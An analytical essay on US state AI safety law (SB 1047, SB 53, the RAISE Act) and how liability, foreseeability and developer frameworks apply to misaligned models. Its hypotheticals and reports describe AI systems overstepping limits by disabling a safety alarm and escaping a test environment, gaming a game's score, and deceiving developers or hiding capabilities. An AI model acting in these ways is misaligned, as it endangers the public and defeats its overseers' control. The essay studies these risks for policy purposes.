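Both current state laws exclude the risk from information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. An early draft of SB 1047 excluded much more, because it covered only harms that would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this might exclude a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's creator could have used a knife just as easily. The bill's author and sponsors said they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, and the committee proposed narrowing the wording to match.

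The committee admitted that its own version was imperfect, partly because the information online might have come from another advanced AI. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act address this by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. The exclusion also seems not to cover most misalignment. If a model breaks into a bank using a publicly known technique, the harm comes from the break-in, so the developer cannot rely on the technique being public.

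A second exclusion covers harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. Without that condition, the exclusion might cover harm from almost every AI agent, because an agent is a model combined with a harness that carries out its outputs. If the model chose which systems to attack and wrote the commands, it contributed materially, even though ordinary software sent them. The exclusion would help a developer whose model only wrote status emails for a port while the port's own faulty program made two cranes collide.

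The two laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion presumably covers an intended military strike. The exclusion's reach is less clear when an agency lawfully uses a model and the model then does something the agency never authorized, because the model's conduct may not be part of the agency's activity.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

The most important limit may be the word "foreseeable", because misalignment is by definition something the developer did not intend, and often did not expect. The original RAISE Act used the word more narrowly. In AGORA's copy, the definition of critical harm uses it only in the rule on intervening human actors. Under that rule, a criminal's unforeseeable conduct could have broken the link between the developer's activities and the harm, but the definition had no matching rule for unforeseeable conduct by the model.

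Under the original RAISE Act, a court deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable" would probably have considered whether anyone could have anticipated it. The amended Act, in the New York State Legislature's text, includes foreseeability in the definition itself, as SB 53 does. The foreseeability test now applies to every listed kind of harm, including harm from a model acting alone.

How much this leaves out depends on how precisely a developer must be able to foresee the failure. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 describes a system that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was training to play a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle in a harbor, crashing into other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. Hardly anyone would have predicted that specific behavior, but people who reward a system for points could predict that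 it might find an unwanted way to collect them.

In negligence cases, courts usually consider whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. If they read SB 53 the same way, "foreseeable" excludes fairly little. The statute names unsupervised theft, cyberattacks and evasion of control, so a developer could hardly claim that these were unforeseeable. On a stricter reading, a developer would have to foresee roughly how the harm happened, and many of the failures that most deserve the name "misalignment" would not count as foreseeable. For example, a developer might know that models sometimes cheat on tests but have no reason to expect one to attack another company's servers to do so.

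What counts as foreseeable also changes as people learn more. In 2024 the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 dealt in "speculative fiction" about "machines run amok". After the Hugging Face intrusion, a developer could not easily dismiss the risk of a model leaving its test environment as fiction. The first company to suffer a new kind of failure therefore has the best case for calling it unforeseeable, and each published account of that kind of failure weakens the case for the next company.

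This gives published test results some legal importance, but it may also discourage thorough testing. A company that tested carelessly can at least try to argue that a failure was unforeseeable, which is harder for a company whose thorough tests found a warning sign. Carelessness should not be an excuse, because "foreseeable" normally refers to what a reasonable company would have anticipated, not what the particular company happened to know. But outsiders would have to show what better tests would have found, even though the developer has most of the evidence about what its model might do and the model may no longer exist in the same form.

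A risk must also be "material", but the laws set no minimum probability. A developer could concede that its model might evade control and cause a billion dollars of damage, but estimate the chance at one in a million. Materiality presumably depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood, but neither statute gives a formula for weighing the two.

Industry had asked for protection of this kind. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 could make developers liable for uses they "could not foresee, let alone block", and argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. This objection is reasonable when a stranger uses a model to commit a crime, but it is weaker for misalignment, where there may be no such user. If the failure was also unforeseeable, the definition of catastrophic risk may cover neither the company's conduct nor the model's. The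 state might then learn of the disaster only through a reporting category that does not depend on foreseeability, such as loss of control causing death or injury.

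## The duty to prevent unreasonable risk in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 contains no such ban, and New York removed its ban before it took effect. SB 1047's ban was part of a longer set of duties that began before training.

### SB 1047 from training to audit

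Before starting a training run above the bill's thresholds, a company would have had to secure the model. The final text in AGORA requires protection against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by highly skilled, well-resourced attackers such as a foreign intelligence service. Imposing this duty before training makes sense because a developer cannot take back a stolen model.

The company would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which means promptly stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The bill let the company decide when to do this, but required it to write down the conditions in advance and to consider what else a shutdown might disrupt, such as a hospital or power grid that depended on the model. Firms that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down a big customer's training runs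 and models.

The company would have had to set out the shutdown conditions in a written safety and security protocol, along with its precautions and tests. The tests had to cover what the model might do after somebody modified it, and whether anyone could use it to build another dangerous model. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request.

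After training, the company had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat its tests. It then had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it. The bill did not specify how to trace them, but logging the commands an AI agent sends would have been an obvious start.

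If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not release the model. It could use the model internally only for training, reasonable evaluation or complying with the law, and not for ordinary work such as writing its accounting software.

From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the company's compliance every year. The chief technology officer, or somebody more senior, would have signed an annual statement, with the first due within 30 days of release. The officer had to describe the critical harms the model might cause, explain how they had verified compliance, and assess the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient even if everyone followed it. This assessment would have been awkward to write, because admitting a serious risk could help the Attorney General if the model later failed, and understating it might contradict the test records. The company had to keep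 those records until five years after withdrawing the model.

### Reasonable care

Many of these duties required "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, defines reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Under this standard, a bad outcome does not prove carelessness, since a patient can die even when the surgeon has done nothing wrong.

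American judges sometimes express the comparison as arithmetic, following a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. A reasonable company would run a $2 million test that removes a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss, because the test prevents an expected loss of $5 million. But nobody has a reliable estimate of P for a new frontier model.

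SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging a developer's care and called them "relevant but not conclusive".

Suppose two developers, Harlow and Pell, each sell a model that runs battery plants, which store electricity for the grid. An operator at one of Harlow's customers asks the model to keep output high. The heat alarm keeps interrupting, so the model raises the temperature at which the alarm goes off. The batteries overheat and catch fire. The fire spreads to a chip factory next door and does $1.2 billion of damage. The same thing happens at one of Pell's customers. Nobody asked either model to change the alarm, but a person who did the same thing might be guilty of recklessly causing a fire, so each disaster would probably have counted as a critical harm.

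| Consideration | Harlow | Pell |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | Calls for 400 simulated tasks in which a safety alarm gets in the model's way | The same |
| Whether the developer followed it | Ran all 400, and in three of them the model switched the alarm off | Ran 20 to meet a launch date, and in one of them the model switched the alarm off |
| Comparison with developers of similar models | Tested more than most | Tested far less than most |
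| Rigor in investigating and managing the risk | Retrained the model, blocked it from switching alarms off and ran 2,000 more tasks without a failure | An engineer reported the result and nobody replied |

Both fires began when the model changed an alarm's temperature setting, which it had not done in either company's tests. Harlow probably took reasonable care, but Pell probably did not, because it abandoned its own protocol and ignored a warning.

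Pell could still have argued that its carelessness made no difference, because Harlow did everything Pell failed to do and Harlow's model caused the same kind of fire. The Attorney General would have replied that Harlow's retraining made its model less likely to interfere with alarms of any kind. A court would then have had to decide whether the same retraining would probably have prevented Pell's fire, which is hard to determine because nobody retrained Pell's model.

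The release ban makes Harlow's position less secure than it appears in the table. The ban depended on whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and the text made no exception for careful developers. At the 95 percent confidence level, 2,000 tasks without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 2,000. If customers ran the task 100,000 times a year, that rate would mean up to about 150 failures. The Attorney General could have argued that this was too many for a product that controls battery plants, however hard Harlow had tried. Harlow would have answered that a risk is unreasonable only if a reasonable company would refuse to take it, which would make Harlow's care relevant again. The bill did not settle which reading was right. The Attorney General's reading is closer to Weil's view that a developer who cannot make a model safe should hold it back.

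If Harlow won, the factory's owner would have to bear the loss or find somebody else to pay. The maker of Gravestein's toaster would usually be worse off than Harlow, because a manufacturer generally pays for a fire caused by a manufacturing defect even if it was careful. SB 1047 left other laws in place, so the owner could have brought a product liability claim, but would have had to persuade a court that a model counts as a product. A duty of reasonable care therefore makes the developer responsible only for failures that better conduct would have avoided.

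### How the standard changed

The legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The amendments changed what a developer would have had to show about its model.

**Positive safety determination.** Under the March draft, a developer had to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes others might later make to the model. A developer that could exclude this possibility could skip the bill's main safeguards; otherwise, it could train the model only with security, a shutdown capability and a protocol in place.

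A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because a developer cannot test a model it has not trained. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the draft only required a developer to determine whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and predicted that most could not do so before training. This is a fair reading of the draft, but it suggests the step would have accomplished little. Harlow and Pell would both have failed to qualify and gone on to the safeguards.

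A later draft let developers claim a similar exemption by giving "reasonable assurance" that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it confusing to ask for this assurance before the model existed. The committee also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill based on the idea that all models of this size are risky. In June it proposed removing the exemption and requiring every covered developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model.

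The committee also rewrote the release ban. Under the earlier version, developers had to "refrain" from releasing such a model. Citing a dictionary definition of the word, the committee worried that this might only require developers to try their best not to release it.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the draft explicitly said reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", though opponents often described it as a demand for proof. Reasonable assurance was probably still stricter than reasonable care, because it concerned how confident the developer could be in the result. Harlow might have run every known test and still been unable to give the assurance, if those tests were not good enough.

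The August amendments adopted reasonable care as the standard throughout the bill. Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers could not foresee every harm. The amendments also added the four considerations, to show how a court might judge a developer's conduct. Brookings expected the change to reduce rigor in safety but increase legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

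The same amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. Y Combinator, which funds startups, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings considers this a misreading, since perjury requires knowingly stating something false. Pell's chief technology officer would have risked jail only for lying about the tests, not for misjudging them.

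### Objections to the standard

Many opponents thought it was too early to legislate because nobody yet knew how to make a frontier model safe. The coalition told the Senate committee that companies were still working out best practices, and that California should wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work. Caltech researchers quoted by Brookings called it "virtually impossible" to reach the level of confidence they believed the bill demanded. The arithmetic in Harlow's case gives them some support, because a few thousand tests cannot rule out a failure that is rare in each use but likely to happen at least once in a hundred thousand.

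Brookings replied that tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill would mostly have clarified what that means for the largest models. What counts as reasonable care also depends on what people know at the time. A court would not usually blame Harlow for leaving out a test that nobody had invented, though it might blame Harlow for selling the model for use in battery plants when no such test existed. Critics who call the duty impossible to meet therefore have to explain how developers already operate under it.

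This reply is convincing about the standard itself but less so about the bill as a whole. Ordinary negligence law mostly takes effect after someone is injured, sues and shows what went wrong. SB 1047 would have required a protocol, test records, an audit and an officer's signature from every covered developer, whether or not anyone was hurt. These documents could also have helped injured people bring ordinary negligence claims. The ban would have made the release itself unlawful, whereas a company that pays damages can usually keep selling its product. Supporters could reasonably call these changes improvements, but they would have done more than clarify existing law.

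Some critics objected that the new standard was vague. SC Media quoted one who asked who would evaluate reasonable care and doubtfully suggested a government board. A court would have decided that in an enforcement case. The bill did create a Board of Frontier Models, but its role was to approve guidance and regulations that developers had to consider or follow. The Senate committee had also worried about how often the March draft used the word "reasonable", although it recognized that the term is common in tort law.

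Calvin partly answered the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about liability for other people's misuse by explaining that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the wrongdoer. The developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. People can also be liable for others' misuse under ordinary negligence law. For example, a company that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed may have to pay for the harm a thief causes with them.

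### Open models and the shutdown requirement

The objection about open release was harder to answer, because changing a model takes far less work than building one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI's advice to customers implied that further training on about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behavior.

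The bill then before the committee would have kept the original developer responsible until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications. It proposed letting a state agency adjust the threshold as evidence accumulated, but this would not have shown developers how to protect a model against other people's changes.

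Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found it careless to publish the weights of a dangerous model, however good its safeguards were at release. Brookings conceded that the bill would have made open release harder to this extent, but added that the difference would matter only if existing tort law did not already lead to the same result. Whether it does depends on how a court would weigh the benefits of open models, such as independent research and competition, against the risk of catastrophe.

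The shutdown requirement caused alarm partly because of its wording. In March it covered a model and all its copies and derivatives. The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and the Assembly committee told open-source developers that their models would not need an "immutable kill switch". A company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran a model. But the June definition also referred to "a covered model" without that limit, so a cautious reader could still think it included copies on other people's computers. The August text applied the limit to covered models as well. According to Brookings, some opponents had ignored similar limits in earlier versions, but in this case the confusion was understandable.

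### Newsom's veto

The Senate gave SB 1047 final approval by 29 votes to 9. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, quoted him calling it a "light touch, commonsense measure". Newsom (2024) disagreed and vetoed the bill, but he wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also accepted that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing.

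Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions". He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and to keep up as the technology changed.

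The argument about small models is an odd reason to reject the bill outright. If smaller models are just as dangerous, the natural remedy is to cover them too, which would have spread the burden to more companies. His point about settings is stronger. In the battery example, a rule for power facilities could have required a person to approve every change to a safety alarm, which might have prevented both fires. But such a rule helps only in settings that legislators have anticipated. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test environment, before anyone had deployed the models in a hospital or a bank. SB 1047's security and shutdown duties would have applied from the start of training.

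Newsom did not suggest in the message that developers should escape responsibility because models act on their own. He wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", a phrase that fits Pell better than Harlow. He did not discuss what should happen when a careful company's model causes a disaster.

Wiener responded that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that tort law already required reasonable care, unless he meant rules written specifically for AI. Both sides had reasons to describe existing law selectively. Supporters could emphasize tort law when critics called the bill burdensome, and the weaknesses of tort law when explaining why the bill was necessary.

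### New York's ban and its removal

About nine months after the veto, New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act, which was much shorter than SB 1047. It required a safety protocol, detailed test records, an annual review and "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the text in AGORA. It also banned a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Unlike SB 1047, it did not require a shutdown capability, an outside audit or a signed statement of compliance, and its duties began before deployment rather than before training.

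The original RAISE Act's ban, like SB 1047's, covered most internal uses as well as public release. The Act gave no list of considerations for judging whether a risk was unreasonable, so courts would probably have borrowed from negligence law. The Attorney General could have sued Pell over the release on launch day, before any fire occurred. SB 1047's final text, by contrast, mostly reserved penalties for violations that caused harm or threatened it imminently.

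If Harlow's model was already on the market and was just as likely to interfere with alarms, Pell could have pointed to the word "create" and argued that its own release created little new risk. A court might have answered that every additional battery plant under a faulty model's control adds to the danger. Pell's argument would have been harder to make under SB 1047, because its ban referred to the risk that the developer's own model would cause or materially enable harm.

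The 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, highlights the new revenue threshold, lower penalties and later start date. It does not discuss the ban, but the duties it describes under the amended Act include neither that prohibition nor the original requirement of appropriate safeguards. Large developers must instead publish and follow their own safety framework, and the state no longer sets its own standard for how much risk is too much.

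Hochul had signed the original Act on condition that the legislature change it. Morrison Foerster presents the result as closer alignment with California, which could make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. Alignment explains only part of the decision to remove the ban, which SB 53 lacks. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and added a filing requirement that California doesn't have, so its legislators were willing to differ from SB 53 and could have kept the ban too. A wish for matching laws also doesn't show that the ban was unworkable, and New York removed it before it could be tested.

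The amended Act adds a ban on deployment, but only for failing to meet filing or payment requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts, and has paid its share of the cost of running the program.

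## The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a large developer sets its own limits on catastrophic risk in a published frontier AI framework and must follow them. Suppose Pell, which ran 20 of its 400 planned tests in the battery example, was a large developer and had promised all 400 in its framework. Stopping at 20 would have broken the law, and the Attorney General could have sued before any fire occurred. If the framework had promised only 20 tests, Pell would have complied.

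### What a developer must write and publish

The framework must cover ten matters. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must explain how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and tampering, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also state how it draws on national and international standards, who inside the company makes sure these processes are carried out, and when it will update the framework.

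Neither state dictates how a developer must address each item in its framework. In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck notes that neither law requires any particular test. A developer could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

The two texts differ slightly. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the framework describes how the developer "approaches" the ten matters. The New York State Legislature's text requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Gluck doubts that the change of verb matters much. The words "in detail" might matter, because New York would have a stronger case than California against a vague framework. Both states can penalize a developer for failing to publish a "compliant" document.

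Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, though no state official has to read the report before the release. The report must include basic information: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, and the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in the system card, a technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

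Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to an office within the Department of Financial Services. They are due every three months by default. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the agency in California, but needs the office's agreement in New York. Both states keep the summaries out of public records, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the company publishes.

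Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither rule applies to reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

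| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new model | Every frontier developer |
| Add risk assessments and results to that report | Large frontier developers |
| Write, publish, follow and annually review a framework | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
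| Avoid misleading statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report problems (SB 53 only) | Every frontier developer |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel (SB 53 only) | Large frontier developers |

The penalty provisions in both states name only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that skipped its basic report would break the law but might not face a fine.

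### "Due care" in the findings

Both legislatures declared that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This sentence is in the findings, and the sections that create duties do not mention due care. Harlow and Pell could each promise 20 tests, run them and comply, even if every careful developer would have run 400.

A court might still make some use of the finding. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Attorney General could argue that a document too thin to mitigate any of those risks is not a framework. Turning the finding into a general standard of care would be harder, because Newsom had vetoed a bill containing such a standard and New York had just repealed one.

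Both laws also leave ordinary negligence claims in place, and twenty tests might satisfy SB 53 but still look careless to a jury.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company called this its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the document in which it ranks dangerous capabilities. OpenAI chose this rating without definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

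In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged the rating required safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do, rather than against hackers who might use it. The first accusation under SB 53 therefore concerned misalignment and was directed at the company.

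The two sides disagreed about when the safeguards became mandatory. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI read it as requiring them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify its meaning. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

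On OpenAI's reading, the answer depended on the model's autonomy, which the company had no definitive way to measure. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have long-range autonomy. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could prove this, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In its system card, OpenAI also promotes the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". It also says there that users can steer the model while it works, so a long task may still fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy. Even so, OpenAI did not resolve its uncertainty about autonomy in favor of caution, though it had done so for hacking.

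SB 53 does not specify how courts should interpret an unclear framework. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against its drafter, which would favor the Midas Project's reading, but they also tend to read penal laws narrowly, which would favor OpenAI's. OpenAI's sincerity might not be a defense, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not breaches of the framework.

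If the clarification in the system card materially changed what the framework required, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. It had no such duty if the clarification only explained the existing text, so companies have a reason to describe their changes as clarifications.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations or confirm that one existed.

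### From Codex to Astra

The dispute over misalignment safeguards returned in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might have crossed its own red lines in the events leading to the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, the Midas Project made new allegations that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

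These allegations concerned a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026. It commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It did publish evaluations under the older Preparedness Framework, which rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

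Outsiders can check this accusation more easily than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search a system card for a risk tier, but nobody had a reliable measure of long-range autonomy. If OpenAI assigned tiers but didn't publish them, it arguably left required results out of its transparency reports, and if it never assigned them, it arguably failed to follow its framework.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices line up with regulatory requirements. On this view, the Preparedness Framework contains the real commitments. Forlini's article treats the newer document as legally binding, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a legal briefing, calls it voluntary. Publishing two frameworks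 can leave even informed readers unsure which one the state can enforce.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face intrusion. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Neither that article nor Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex, and the complaint about that model appears to have led to no announced penalty. OpenAI may still have to answer for its published assurances under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta calls its safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

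### Whether companies can weaken their own promises

A company that writes its own obligations can also change them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

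SB 53 allows changes of this kind. If the policy was Anthropic's framework under the law, or part of it, Anthropic had 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not require the justification to be convincing, and the state has no power to reject it. A company that keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework may be able to weaken the policy without justifying the change to the state, provided it doesn't mislead the public.

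The 30 days also start after the change, so Pell could cut its promise from 400 tests to 20 on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change a month later. If its website still showed the old promise during that month, Pell might be breaking the rule against misleading statements. Changing the number after the release would not help, because Pell would already have broken its promise. The duty to follow the framework therefore works better against a company that forgets its promises or ignores them under pressure than against one whose lawyers plan ahead.

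Making promises enforceable may lead companies to promise less. After the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, a cautious lawyer would probably advise replacing "we will run 400 tests" with "we will test as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a stricter SB 1047, gave no company a grade above C+ in its 2026 AI Safety Index. Its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). SB 53 didn't necessarily cause this, since competition gave the companies reasons to weaken their commitments anyway, but the grades suggest that the law was not enough to prevent it.

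Supporters of the law can answer that voluntary promises were weaker. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework mostly risked embarrassment. Now a large developer risks a penalty if it abandons its framework, leaves out one of the ten matters or ignores what it wrote. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires little, which he thought made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". But his organization could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because the law made the company's own rules binding.

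The duty to justify changes may also matter in later lawsuits. A company that lowers its standards because its competitors are moving faster must give a written reason. If its model then injures people, their lawyers will want to use that reason as evidence. The company could give a vaguer reason, but a misleading account of how it manages catastrophic risk would be a separate violation.

How much of an improvement SB 53 is depends on the alternative. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If the choice was between SB 53 and no law, SB 53 is an improvement because it binds companies to their promises, even though they can revise them. But it lacks the fixed limit on risk that New York's abandoned release ban would have set. Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not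 enough". Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him in arguing against using the law as a national standard.

### Whistleblowers

A promise about testing is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can see the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. The accusations against OpenAI, for example, came from a nonprofit that read published documents. Reading those documents can reveal a missing risk tier, but if a company reported 400 tests and had run only 20, probably only an insider would know.

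SB 53 protects some of those insiders. Pell's engineer, whose report that the model had switched off an alarm went unanswered, would probably be a "covered employee", which includes staff responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. She could take her information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the problem. She would need reasonable cause to believe either that Pell's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that Pell had violated SB 53. The violation would be much easier to show, since she would only have to compare 20 tests with the 400 in the framework.

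Pell could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop her from reporting, or punish her for it. If it fired her, she would have to prove that her report probably contributed to the decision. Pell would then need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could order temporary relief while the case continued, and would have to consider whether her treatment might discourage other safety staff from reporting. If she won, the court could make Pell pay her legal fees.

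Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. The company must send the person who raised a concern monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, but withhold each report from anyone accused in it. Under these rules, nobody at Pell could lawfully have left a report made through this channel unanswered.

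The protections have limits. An engineer on the sales team who found the same test records would probably not be a covered employee, although SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for her. The list of recipients does not include journalists or groups like the Midas Project. Gluck notes that the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York would have to rely on other laws.

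Some parts of the whistleblower chapter are broader than the rest of SB 53. They cover a frontier developer's general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as well as its frontier models, and they count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if it leads only to property damage. An employee could therefore be protected when reporting a risk that the company's published framework does not have to address. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymized summary of employee reports, which should give the public the first official indication of how often people use these rules.

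### Auditors and other outside checks

Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, which is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq. The audits are annual and begin in 2028. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". That endorsement makes it harder to argue that SB 53 went as far as industry would accept. SB 1047 would also have required annual audits, but SB 315 is modeled on SB 53 and omits SB 1047's broader duty of reasonable care.

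An auditor with access to company records could have settled some of the arguments about OpenAI fairly quickly, such as whether it ever assigned the missing tiers. Auditing is less useful when the company promised little. A perfect audit of Pell could confirm that it ran the 20 tests it promised, but not that 20 were enough.

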